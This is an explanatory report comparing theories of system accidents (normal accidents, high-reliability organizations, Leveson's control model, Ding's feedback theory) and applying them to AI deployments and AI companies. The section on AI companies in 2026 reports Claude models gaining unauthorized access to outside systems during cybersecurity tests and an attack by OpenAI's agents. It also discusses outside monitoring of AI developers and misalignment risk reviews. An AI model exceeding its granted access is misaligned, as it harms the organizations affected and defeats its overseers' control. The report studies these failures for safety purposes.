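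The experiment used a computer simulation of an office lighting system with manual switches and sensors for movement, daylight and the door. Thirty-two volunteers from the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health carried out three sets of tasks, each in a more complex and a simpler version. Half the volunteers followed one order and half another, to keep practice and tiredness from distorting the comparison. After each set, they rated how predictable the system was, how easily they could observe what it was doing, and how easy it was to use. Observers who did not know the purpose of the research took notes, which made up 30 percent of the scores. Sammarco discarded the answers of four volunteers who had given almost everything top marks, which did not match the observers' notes.

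He tested six hypotheses, three on whether the 15 measures were correlated with predictability, observability and usability, and three on whether the more complex version scored lower on each. The table gives the range of median ratings across the three sets of tasks, on a scale from 1 (worst) to 5 (best).

| | More complex version | Simpler version |
|---|---|---|
| Predictability | 2.4 to 2.6 | 4.4 to 5.0 |
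| Observability | 3.8 to 4.1 | 4.4 to 5.0 |
| Usability | 3.8 to 4.0 | 4.3 to 4.7 |

The simpler version scored significantly higher on all three. Complexity reduced predictability the most, as one would expect from Perrow's account of baffled operators. Only five of the 15 measures had a correlation above 0.25, the threshold Sammarco set. The number of independent paths around a single critical variable had the highest correlation, at 0.54, and the other four were between 0.27 and 0.32.

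Some evidence from aviation is similar. Sammarco's dissertation describes a study by Vakil (2000), who counted the independent paths in the rules that switch an airliner's automatic flight system between modes. The mode changes with the most paths tended to be the ones pilots found complex.

These results support one step in Perrow's argument, that complex connections make a system harder for its operators to understand, but they do not show that such systems have more accidents. Sammarco warned that nobody could predict outcomes from his measures alone, and that he had tested one system on a fairly uniform group of people, many of them engineers. He also left out Perrow's attributes of tight coupling, such as time pressure and lack of slack, and nobody in the experiment had to find a fault before it spread.

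### Hospitals

Tamuz and Harrison (2006), in *Improving Patient Safety in Hospitals*, applied Perrow's normal accident theory and the theory of high-reliability organizations to five common safety practices, including having two people check a drug and having doctors order drugs by computer. They used normal accident theory to identify harm that the practices themselves might cause. When two people check a drug, each may rely on the other to catch a mistake. Computer ordering prevents many errors, such as misread handwriting, but it tightens the coupling between a doctor's order and the patient. A wrong default dose can reach patients on every ward before anyone notices a pattern.

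The theory of high-reliability organizations drew attention to whether staff stay alert and whether junior staff can challenge senior ones. Tamuz and Harrison concluded that this theory and normal accident theory each reveal problems that the other tends to miss. They did not rate hospitals for complexity and coupling or compare such ratings with harm to patients, so their work shows that normal accident theory can suggest what to look for but does not test whether it predicts accidents.

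*The Relationship between High-reliability practice and Hospital-acquired conditions* (Randall, Slovensky and colleagues, 2021) made that kind of comparison for the rival theory. It surveyed American children's hospitals about how far they had adopted high-reliability practices, and compared the answers with a combined measure of serious harm. Hospitals' overall scores for adopting the practices had no significant association with harm, but higher scores for safety culture were significantly associated with less harm (odds ratio 0.63, where 1 would mean no association).

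This is weak support for the rival theory. Only 25 of the 95 invited organizations were in the final analysis, and organizations that take part in such a survey may differ from the rest. Randall and colleagues also tested several scores, which makes it more likely that one would look significant by chance. With so few organizations, the lack of a clear overall result is not strong evidence against the theory either.

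### Has anyone tested such ratings on AI deployments?

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have rated AI deployments for interactive complexity and tight coupling and then compared the ratings with accidents. The claim that these properties predict where AI will cause catastrophes is therefore based on reasoning and on evidence from older technologies.

*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* comes closest in aim, since it offers a framework for analysing an AI system before it fails. Its case studies show how to apply the framework but do not check whether the results are right. Flehmig and colleagues use a list of attributes to classify AI systems that support human operators as complex socio-technical systems. That may be a fair description, but if every such system is complex, the label cannot help predict which ones will have accidents.

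Researchers have made more progress in measuring how teams of AI agents fail. *EAIR* (2026) aims to measure the risks that arise when agents in a company's systems interact, and argues that earlier work identified the risky behaviour but gave companies no way to measure it. Such a tool could supply part of a complexity rating, but researchers would still have to test whether deployments that score badly later have more accidents.

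Tests of agent teams do compare structure with outcomes. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026), a review of medical AI agents, describes tests called MedSentry, in which teams that shared a pool of information were the most vulnerable to cascades. Decentralized teams stopped local errors from spreading. The review concludes that a team's resilience depends on its layout rather than on each agent's accuracy. This conclusion is too strong, because Xie and colleagues found large differences between two teams with the same layout. The tests also took place outside hospitals, without the staff and equipment that would make up most of a real system.

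Several failures can combine in either a system accident or a component failure accident, and Perrow distinguishes the two by whether the sequence is foreseeable. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), a study of how well AI agents coordinate, found that 67 percent of failed runs had failures in at least two of the four stages of the work. Failures at the integration stage never occurred alone, which the study attributes to that stage coming late and nearly always following an earlier failure. If that sequence is foreseeable, it is a component failure accident.

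Averages from short tests may also hide the worst cases. *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?* (2026) found that cascades in teams of agents are heavy-tailed, meaning most are small but a few are very large. These cascades were chains of reasoning in which agents delegate work or contradict each other, and most do no harm. If errors spread similarly, a few hundred ordinary runs could miss the largest cascades and make a dangerous team look safe.

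Public databases of AI incidents cannot show whether complexity and coupling predict accidents, because they do not record the deployments that had no incident. Perrow criticized accident investigations for the same omission. If half the incidents in a database involved tightly coupled systems, we would still need to know what share of all deployments were tightly coupled before concluding that coupling predicts incidents.

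A fair test would be easier to run on AI agents than on refineries, because companies can log every action an agent takes and often use the same model in many settings. Researchers could rate each deployment before launch, match those with similar hazards, and count how many failures per million actions spread to another system. Accidents would be too rare to count at first, but hazards in the safety-engineering sense might not be. Kroll and colleagues define these hazards as states that come before a loss, such as an agent holding a password it should not have.

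The test need not be large. Suppose deployments in complex, tightly coupled systems averaged two spreading failures a year, and matched deployments elsewhere averaged one. A one-year study of 30 deployments of each kind would record about 60 failures in the first group and 30 in the second. If the failures were independent and both groups had the same underlying failure rate, a gap that wide would appear in fewer than one in 500 such studies.

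## High-reliability organizations as a rival explanation

Some organizations run complex and tightly coupled technology for decades with very few serious accidents. In the mid-1980s, Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and other researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began studying how they do it. The group called them high-reliability organizations, and its work became the best-known alternative to Perrow's theory.

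If the high-reliability explanation is right, then of two organizations running systems with the same structure and the same hazard, the one that trains constantly, checks its own work and listens to junior staff should have far fewer accidents. In its strongest form, the explanation implies that the way an organization is run determines whether its use of a technology is safe, and that the system's structure hardly matters. A regulator deciding whether a hospital may let an AI system control drug pumps would then study the hospital's habits before studying how the pumps are connected.

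According to *The Legacy of the High Reliability Organization Project* (Bourrier, 2011), La Porte regarded his group's research as a follow-up to Perrow's rather than a challenge to it, but Perrow disagreed.

### Fieldwork at sea

The group's first three cases were the American air traffic control system, the electricity operations of a California power company, and flight operations on two nuclear-powered aircraft carriers, the *Enterprise* and the *Carl Vinson*. It later added the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant. The researchers interviewed staff and watched them at work, whereas Perrow and Sagan relied mainly on documents written after something had gone wrong.

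The researchers followed aircraft carrier crews under four captains, from training off California to the South China Sea. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) quotes an officer who compared the job to running San Francisco Airport with a single short runway that rocks from side to side, live bombs lying about, and a crew of 20-year-olds. Almost the whole crew changed every forty months, and half the officers left each year. Nobody on board knew every task needed for safe flying, and the manuals described single tasks without explaining how they fitted together.

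Crews learned this during the "workup", a training period that began with one aircraft at a time and gradually moved to denser traffic. On one ship, the navy shortened the workup by two weeks to save money. The crew had to finish training during a demanding exercise, and the researchers saw the risks to people and equipment rise. This is the closest the study comes to an experiment, because the training changed while the ship stayed the same. But it involved only one ship, and the researchers judged risk from observation rather than by counting accidents.

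The three organizations achieved reliability in different ways. The power company and the air traffic system relied on careful selection, stable teams and long experience. The navy had to manage with young crews and constant turnover, and Rochlin and his colleagues came to think the turnover helped. Newcomers kept asking why things were done a certain way, and almost everyone was teaching someone else, so the crew had little chance to become complacent.

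### How authority moved on the flight deck

An aircraft carrier has a steep formal hierarchy, and the researchers expected a constant series of formal orders. During busy flight operations, they found a much flatter structure. Events on deck moved too fast to ask permission up the chain of command, so even the lowest-ranking sailor had a duty to stop flights if something looked wrong. Superiors might review the decision later, but they did not punish sailors for being wrong and often publicly praised those who were right.

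Officers planned the next day's flights by arguing, in person and by phone, and a senior officer decided only if they deadlocked. One officer described these arrangements as "overlays" that covered the formal organization at different times, depending on the task. The Field Guide, an online resource on psychological safety research, similarly reports that La Porte and Paula Consolini saw authority on deck shift with the pace of operations. It adds that such a system works only if junior people can speak up about what they notice.

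High-reliability researchers dispute Perrow's claim that no organization can combine central control with local judgement. They point to an aircraft carrier that used both, at different times and for different decisions. Their answer is incomplete because it does not help a crew that has no safe way to stop.

Crews also checked each other continuously. Four engines controlled the cables that stopped a landing aircraft, and sailors had to set each one for the aircraft's weight and speed. Up to a dozen people around the ship listened as the settings were read out. Experienced crew reacted almost at once to anything out of place, even though they did not follow every word.

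### The five hallmarks

In 1999 Karl Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld condensed the research into five hallmarks of high-reliability organizations, which Dietterich later applied to AI. They called the fifth "underspecification of structures", and Weick and Sutcliffe renamed it "deference to expertise" in a later book. The carrier study contains an example of each hallmark.

| Hallmark | Meaning | Practice on the carriers |
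|---|---|---|
| Preoccupation with failure | Staff study every mistake and near miss, and treat a quiet spell as a reason to look harder | Written flight rules forbid actions that had caused past accidents |
| Reluctance to simplify | People with different backgrounds offer competing explanations | New officers question routines that long-serving petty officers defend |
| Sensitivity to operations | Someone always knows what the system is doing and whether it makes sense | Many listeners follow each landing on several channels |
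| Commitment to resilience | Teams practise handling surprises | Most officers can take over several jobs besides their own |
| Deference to expertise | Decisions go to whoever knows most, whatever their rank | Any sailor on deck can stop flights |

The carriers did not fit the first hallmark perfectly. Nobody had to report a wrong cable setting if someone corrected it in time, so the navy had no count of these near misses, even though a wrong setting could drop an aircraft into the sea.

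### What successful cases can prove

The Berkeley group chose organizations because they were already successful, and Bourrier stresses that the group never meant to test a large sample to see which ones qualified. This was a sensible way to find out what good organizations do, but it is poorly suited to showing what makes them safe. If the ten safest organizations in an industry all hold a daily briefing, but the ten most dangerous ones do too, the briefings don't explain the difference in safety.

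Reliable organizations may also have habits that do nothing. *Organizing for Reliability* retells the story of an army gun drill in which nobody could explain one soldier's part until a veteran of the First World War recognized it as holding the horses. The book suggests that high-reliability organizations probably have such relics too, and an observer listing their practices could easily include them.

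The carriers' best statistic has a similar weakness. By April 1987, aircraft had landed on the *Enterprise* 250,000 times, which took about a million cable settings, with no recorded error that led to the loss of an aircraft. Experienced crew recalled six or seven serious errors across the whole fleet in twenty years, and the researchers estimated the rate at about one per million settings. At that rate, an average carrier would have a 37 percent chance of getting through a million settings without a serious error. The figures show that the fleet was very reliable at this task, but not that the *Enterprise* was better than other ships or which of its habits mattered.

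Perrow accused the researchers of "going native", or becoming too close to the people they studied. The carrier article gives this charge some support. The researchers published it in the navy's own journal, thanked the navy for hosting them and warned against cutting the time ships spend at sea. But they could only see how crews really worked by getting close to them, because so little of it was written down.

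Comparing similar organizations is a better test. Bourrier did fieldwork at four nuclear plants, including Diablo Canyon, and found that staff at some plants often departed from official procedures while staff at others rarely did. She attributed the difference to how each plant organized its work. This is good evidence that organization changes behaviour when the technology is similar, although she compared informal adjustments, not accidents.

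It is also hard to decide what counts as the organization. *Organizing for Reliability* notes that the Berkeley group studied units such as flight operations, which may not have been typical of the larger organizations around them. The US Navy, whose flight operations the group studied, also ran the cruiser *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing everyone on board. In 2001 one of the navy's submarines, the *Greeneville*, surfaced beneath a Japanese fishing vessel and sank it. APSF (2003), the newsletter of an American foundation for safety in anaesthesia, reported that two of the submarine's crew had not questioned their captain, although their jobs required them to. It concluded that the *Greeneville* had gone from high to low reliability "in a matter of hours".

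If an organization can lose its reliability that fast, a good rating is little help in predicting an accident later the same day. And if researchers withdraw the "high-reliability" label after an accident, no accident can count against the theory. Perrow's chart had the same circularity. Rochlin disliked the label for a related reason and thought "reliability-seeking" might have been better. Researchers could still call an organization reliability-seeking after an accident, so they could at least count how often such organizations have accidents.

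### Sagan's test on nuclear weapons

Sagan made the debate famous with *The Limits of Safety* (1993). Bourrier credits him with first presenting the two theories as competitors, one optimistic and the other pessimistic. Sagan tested both on the American nuclear arsenal. The armed forces had strict discipline, ample money, layers of backups and strong reasons to avoid an accident, so if good organization could prevent accidents anywhere, it should have done so there. Instead, he found a long series of near misses, which led him to side with Perrow.

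One of them happened in October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis. A guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm that also rang at other bases in the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring instead set off the alarm for fighters with nuclear weapons to take off. The pilots believed war had begun. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway and flashing his lights.

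Sagan could point out that a safety device interacted with a hidden wiring fault in a way nobody foresaw, and that the officer only just reached the runway in time. A supporter of the Berkeley group could correctly reply that someone close to the problem noticed it, acted without waiting for orders and prevented any harm, which is what commitment to resilience means.

The lack of an accidental detonation does not settle the matter either, just as the 17 American chemical releases did not show how likely another Bhopal was. If there had been, hypothetically, 30 near misses, each with a 1-in-20 chance of causing a detonation, the chance of no detonation would still have been 21 percent.

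It would help to know how many safeguards remained each time someone stopped the sequence. If the Volk Field fighters had taken off, their pilots would still have needed to find a target and decide to fire. A near miss with several independent safeguards left is evidence for a strong organization, while one in which only a single improvised act prevented an accident looks more like luck. Sagan's verdict is most persuasive for the second kind. It also concerns one military system, in which secrecy and rivalry between services made it harder to learn from mistakes, so it does not show that every organization would do as badly.

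### Safe design and reliable danger

Leveson and colleagues object that the organizations in the Berkeley studies were safer by design than either side assumed. Their case is strong for air traffic control, where the spacing of aircraft loosens the coupling. Rochlin and colleagues concede this in a footnote, writing that controllers "deliberately stay far away from the edge", unlike carrier crews.

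Even on the carriers, safety depended partly on design. The four cable engines were in separate compartments, and a different team set each one by hand, so one team's mistake could not affect the other engines. Only a wrong order from the tower could affect more than one, and the navy had added further checks against that. Researchers who credit the whole safety record to alert crews overlook the benefit of this layout. Carriers are still a difficult case for Leveson's argument, because much of their work involves fuel, explosives and moving aircraft in a very small space, with little slack.

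Her group's other objection is that reliability is different from safety. A reliable system does what its users want every time, whereas a safe one does no serious harm. The two can conflict. When a sailor stops flights, for example, the ship becomes safer but worse at launching aircraft. Rochlin and colleagues accept that in wartime the navy would take more risks to get ships to sea. The distinction matters especially for AI agents. An agent that always finds some way to finish its task is highly reliable, but the same persistence may make it unsafe, because it keeps going when it should stop and ask.

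### Conditions that AI deployers may lack

The Berkeley group originally reserved the label "high-reliability organization" for organizations in which society tolerates almost no failure. Bourrier notes that the group never considered NASA one of them. Companies have since adopted the term as a mark of excellence, so it is worth checking whether an organization using AI shares the features of the original cases.

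| Condition | In the organizations studied | In organizations using AI |
|---|---|---|
| Stable technology | Air traffic control seldom changed its equipment, and carriers changed a routine only after a unit had shown that the new one worked better | Suppliers may replace a model within months |
| Long experience | The navy had flown from carriers for decades | Staff may know their own plant or hospital well, but have used AI agents for a few years at most |
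| Ample resources | Ships carried spare equipment and trained constantly | Large developers are rich, but a deployer may be using AI to save on staff |
| Close oversight | Colleagues watched each other's work, and the public expected almost no failures | Strict in aviation and nuclear power, much looser in most office work |

The lack of experience may be the hardest problem to fix. A carrier could absorb so many newcomers because its chief petty officers had often spent many years in one specialty, but no company has anyone who has supervised AI agents for twenty years.

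In 1987 the Soviet Union was fitting out a large new aircraft carrier. Rochlin and colleagues predicted that its navy would need several workups, of perhaps two or three years each, to approach Western performance, and that people would die along the way unless the navy was remarkably lucky. So on the group's own account, organizations do not start out highly reliable, and they may learn partly from accidents. This is a serious problem if an early accident could be catastrophic. It is also a problem if a company changes its AI model twice a year, since the staff's experience with the old model may be a poor guide to the new one.

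A power company is in a better position than most because it already has experienced operators, spare capacity and a regulator. It could keep these advantages by changing models rarely and only after a trial, as the carriers did with new routines. A start-up that runs its whole business with agents may have none of the four conditions, but its hazard will usually be smaller too.

### Dietterich's three lessons

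Dietterich concluded from this research that people and AI systems together should form a high-reliability organization. The AI system would monitor its own behaviour and the team's for anomalies and near misses, and would detect problems beyond its abilities and pass them to the right person. He also recommended combining diverse models so that one model's error does not determine the outcome, which works only if the models fail on different inputs.

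Dietterich's second lesson is not to deploy AI where the surrounding organization cannot become highly reliable. His example was face recognition by the South Wales police. At 15 public events, the system found 234 people with outstanding arrest warrants and gave 2,451 false alarms, so about 91 percent of its alarms were wrong. He thought the police could still use it reliably if people checked every alarm and looked for patterns in the errors. But he could not imagine how an officer with a body camera could do this while confronting someone who might be armed.

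There were about 180 alarms per event. If each took two minutes to check, three people could check them all in two hours, whereas the officer on the street has a few seconds. The police force, its training and the software could all be the same in both cases, but the lack of time makes reliable use impossible in the second. Dietterich's rule is good advice, but to apply it a deployer has to ask how tightly coupled the situation is. The rival theory has not replaced Perrow's here, because coupling limits what good organization can achieve.

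Dietterich's third lesson is that AI systems should monitor the people around them for problems such as overconfidence and reduced attention, and should have the power to halt operations. A sailor on deck has the same power, but the software's judgement of what counts as overconfidence would be much harder to check than a sailor's report of a loose cable.

### How AI companies compared in 2026

Most of the public evidence about AI companies as organizations concerns two developers, Anthropic and OpenAI. Their habits matter outside the companies because a fault that a developer misses can reach every customer at once.

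In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed some records. Staff came across those records in August while gathering material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and found a fourth case from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious. It told everyone affected.

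The second search is a good example of preoccupation with failure, since the company treated one missed case as a sign that there might be more. But the January case had gone unnoticed for about seven months, so the people affected could not have been warned promptly. One outside partner built the tests behind all four cases, and those tests had internet access when they were supposed to have none. Anthropic discovered the cases by reading old records, whereas a carrier crew tries to catch a wrong setting before the aircraft lands.

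The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company disclosed a longer lapse, an eleven-month gap in its filters against chemical and biological misuse that it had not noticed at the time. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing this, since few outsiders would otherwise have known. Still, the length of the gap suggests weak sensitivity to operations, because nobody was routinely checking that the safeguard worked.

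Anthropic also seems to have simplified too soon. In a letter to Congress, it described the Claude incidents as "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not as evidence of misaligned goals. It later backed away from this claim. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a public reply to critics in which the chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the company could have handled the letter better. Blaming one cause was the mistake that reluctance to simplify is meant to prevent, although correcting it in public was better than not doing so.

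In October, three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), agreed with Anthropic in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment was low. But they thought this was mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and gave less credit to safeguards or training. They therefore attributed the low risk more to a limited hazard than to a reliable organization, and that protection will weaken as models improve. They also called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly brief and relied only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but removed nothing from it.

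METR has since gained much closer access. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff members company hardware, office space and nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk team. Akinai (2026), a Japanese news editor, reported that Anthropic could not veto their published risk analysis. In November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors. Carrier crews accepted that colleagues would be "just watching" them, and embedded assessors could watch AI companies in a similar way. Anthropic found the fourth Claude incident while preparing records for METR, which suggests that assessors may help even before they arrive.

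Two reports from November show the value and limits of this access. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but was willing to disagree in public, saying it thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that automates AI research. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that the company had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from competitors. Readers therefore cannot check the assessment's conclusion against that evidence.

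Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued that METR is too small and too close to the company, and that Anthropic could withdraw whatever authority METR has. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. Benton (2026) announced in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that he was moving to METR. His inside knowledge of Anthropic's safety work makes him a better assessor, but an auditor of company accounts would normally have to stay away from a recent employer. The Berkeley researchers accused of "going native" faced the same trade-off between inside knowledge and independence, although they never claimed to be inspectors.

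Benton also wrote that competition pushes every leading AI company to spend too little on safety, and that Anthropic had avoided an incident as bad as the July attack by OpenAI's agents partly through luck. The carriers faced no such pressure, since no rival was trying to launch aircraft sooner, and the researchers rarely saw officers hoard information. Amodei replied to similar criticism by listing safety measures that had cost Anthropic money, including strict filters against biological misuse and a delay to its Mythos model. These measures show that the company sometimes puts safety first, but not that it would keep doing so if it fell behind.

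Deference to expertise is the hallmark that outsiders can judge least well. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Balesni believed the company had fired them for putting safety before its short-term interests. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the July attack. He said that talking to METR was his job.

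Both accounts could be partly true, and OpenAI has not published enough detail for outsiders to decide. A company has to protect secrets, and a high-reliability organization also enforces its rules strictly. But the three researchers feared that OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly, which could happen even if the company's account is correct. Staff who do not know exactly which rule the three broke may avoid outside evaluators. A sailor on a carrier's deck has a much clearer rule, because no one is punished for stopping flights in good faith, even by mistake.

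## Explanations that look to system design and software development

Perrow mostly took a system's structure as given, and the Berkeley group studied the people who run it. Two other explanations start with the people who design a system or write its software. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that accidents happen when nobody adequately controls a hazard. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that military software contributes to accidents because its developers hear from users too late. Neither treats accidents as inevitable or mainly blames the culture of the organization that operates the system.

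### Safety as a control problem

Engineers can measure how reliably a valve opens, but Leveson and colleagues think they can't judge whether it is safe without considering the rest of the plant. Their method starts from safety constraints, which are conditions the whole system must maintain, such as keeping a high-power source off whenever its access door is open. An accident happens when nothing enforces a constraint. This can happen because a part breaks, but it can also happen when every part works as specified, as on the Mars Polar Lander.

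Decisions can combine in the same way. Before the Zeebrugge ferry disaster of 1987, different people made decisions about the ship's design, the harbour, the cargo, the passengers and the timetable. Each decision could look right to the person making it, because nobody saw how it would interact with the others.

Leveson describes control as a loop. A controller (a person, a team or a program) acts on a process. It chooses its actions using a process model, which is its picture of the process's current state. Feedback keeps that model up to date. The operators at Three Mile Island cut the water flow because their process model was wrong.

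Control loops also form a hierarchy. Operators control equipment, managers control operators through budgets and procedures, and regulators control companies through rules. Each level depends on reports from the one below. When two controllers share a process, each may assume the other has acted.

Analysts apply these ideas through System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) describes in four steps. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them, draw the control loops, work out how each action could become unsafe, and look for circumstances that would make it unsafe. They can start before the system is built, when changes are cheapest. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) points out that an action can be unsafe even when the whole loop is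 working, because of conditions around the system.

Complexity and coupling still matter in this account, but as choices engineers make in a particular design. Perrow treated the two as independent. Leveson and colleagues argue that coupling produces interactive complexity, because parts interact only if something links them. A designer can therefore reduce both by removing a link.

Adding a safeguard can create new risks. Dulac and colleagues describe the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan, where in 1966 a piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Perrow would take this as a sign that safeguards backfire. Kroll and colleagues agree with Leveson that an added control can help if engineers derive it from an explicit model of the whole system and keep checking it against that model.

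### A robotaxi fleet in a power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put out traffic lights across the city. Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service there, had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. In doubtful cases, a car could request remote confirmation before driving on. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many confirmation requests that a backlog formed. Some cars added to the congestion while they waited for replies. Mijares Torres (2025) reported in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* that cars stopped mid-ride across the city.

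In Leveson's terms, the car's software was the controller, the car's movement through traffic was the process, and the possible actions were to drive on, wait or ask. Each car's picture of the junction could be correct, but the feedback it had asked for came too late. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) warn of this problem in AI companies in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, since slow monitoring can make an otherwise sound safeguard ineffective.

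The delay can appear suddenly, even if no car drives any worse than before. Suppose remote staff can answer ten requests a minute. If eight arrive each minute, they keep up. If 15 arrive, the queue grows by five a minute, so after half an hour 150 cars are waiting and the newest will wait 15 minutes.

The management control loop above the cars also had a fault. Waymo had introduced the confirmation rule early in its deployment, and the rule had worked in smaller power cuts, so managers' reassuring feedback came from a fleet and outages of a different size. Treating each car separately would also have hidden part of the problem. A commentary from Stanford CIS, a research centre on law and technology, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order.

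Perrow's terms also fit this case, because the cars shared a common-mode connection to the remote staff and the congestion formed a feedback loop. Leveson's analysis is more useful for choosing a remedy. Waymo decided to send its cars information about regional outages, which improves the cars' process model and should reduce their requests to the staff.

### How well the control model has been tested

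The claim that accidents come from inadequate control is almost true by definition, since any accident shows that some control was missing. A fairer test of this explanation is whether analysts find the hazards beforehand. The best long record that Leveson and colleagues cite is SUBSAFE, a US Navy programme that guards submarines against flooding. In 45 years, the navy had lost no submarine in the programme through a failure of hull integrity. But SUBSAFE deals with one narrow hazard in an organization without competitors, and Leveson and colleagues doubt that others could copy it unchanged.

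Applying the method to AI has produced useful questions but no accident record. Carlucci and colleagues applied STPA and two related methods to a generic AI company whose staff use AI agents to write code. They drew on public safety documents and found someone with authority to expand a deployment but nobody with matching authority to shrink it, though companies may have such a person and not say so. Carlucci and colleagues also accept that different analysts would probably list different hazards. Leveson criticized Perrow's definitions as vague. Her own method also depends on judgement, but it leaves a record that others can check.

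Leveson's group also simulated NASA's programme to return astronauts to the Moon. Rushing development created so much rework that it shortened the schedule by less than 2 percent, and it made the design much less safe. This result comes from a model rather than an observed programme, but it suggests that some accidents begin during development.

### Ding's theory of late feedback

Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, centres his explanation on software development. The American military has usually bought software through a "waterfall" process, in which contractors fix the requirements, then design, build, test and deliver the product. Soldiers and sailors might not try it until near the end.

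Ding traces accidents to this process in three ways. Developers build confusing screens because they don't know what users need in a crisis, and they miss hazards because they don't know how people will use the system. When users report a fault, the design is too expensive to change.

Ding tested his theory by tracing the history of three accidents and one success, using investigation reports, declassified documents and interviews with people who had built or tested the systems. If Perrow is right, the accidents should have come from new and unexpected interactions. If the high-reliability researchers are right, operators should have lacked training or experience. If Ding is right, the problems should have been foreseeable years earlier. The strongest evidence for his theory would be a known fault that did not make the system more complex and that better training could not have overcome.

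| Case | Evidence for normal accident theory | Evidence for high-reliability research | Evidence for Ding's theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| USS *Vincennes*, 1988 | The computer may have given the airliner's track number to another aircraft | The crew had little experience with the system under stress | The display did not show whether an aircraft was climbing |
| Patriot missiles, 2003 | Radars close together created false missile tracks | Inexperienced crews relied too much on automation | A known weakness in identifying friendly aircraft went unfixed |
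| USS *McCain*, 2017 | The steering controls were needlessly complex | The crew was tired and poorly trained | The navy did not consult its own experts on the controls |
| Kabul airlift, 2021 | The operation was complex and hurried, yet the software coped | The 17-day operation left little time to learn | Developers worked closely with users and fixed faults quickly |

### Three accidents and an airlift

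The crew of the *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air flight 655, with 290 people on board, because they mistook it for a fighter. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending. They decided to fire about four minutes after it appeared on radar. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA, had argued in the 1970s for a display of how quickly an aircraft's altitude was changing. Without one, operators had to compare readings taken at different times. Jaffe's managers replied that the screen had little room, that operators already had a lot to read, and that the navy had never asked for it.

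Jaffe gave Ding this account in 2023, nearly fifty years later, so hindsight may have shaped it. But a government audit based on interviews from before the shootdown found that Aegis tests were unrealistic because crews could guess where and when the test threats would appear.

The confusion over track numbers fits Perrow's explanation better. The computer may have reassigned the airliner's number to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier, so crew members who asked about that number would have seen a descending plane. Ding replies that Aegis should have warned them of the change. That is reasonable, but after any surprising combination of events someone can say the developers should have allowed for it, so the reply does not show that Ding's explanation is better than Perrow's.

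In the 2003 Iraq war, Patriot missiles shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. Between the two shootdowns, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot destroyed the Patriot battery with a missile. Ding counts all three incidents, a quarter of the Patriot's 12 engagements, while the U.S. Army Research Laboratory counts only the two shootdowns and gives a rate of 18 percent.

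The false missile tracks may explain the loss of the F/A-18, but not the other two incidents. The Patriot had identified friendly aircraft poorly in training. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* reports that the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, called the problem "not exactly a surprise" and could not understand why nobody had fixed it. Better training would have had a limited effect, because the crew that fired on the Tornado had about one minute to decide. This is the best of Ding's cases, though late feedback was not the only cause. SpaceNews reported that the panel also blamed the Patriot's high degree of autonomy and poor sharing of data between sensors.

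The destroyer *John S. McCain* hit an oil tanker near Singapore in 2017, and ten sailors died. While shifting control of the propellers, a crew member accidentally transferred the steering to another station. The helmsman thought the ship had lost its steering, but steering was available the whole time, according to GlobalSpec, an engineering news site. Leveson would call the helmsman's mistaken belief a wrong process model. The collision happened about three minutes after the loss of steering was reported.

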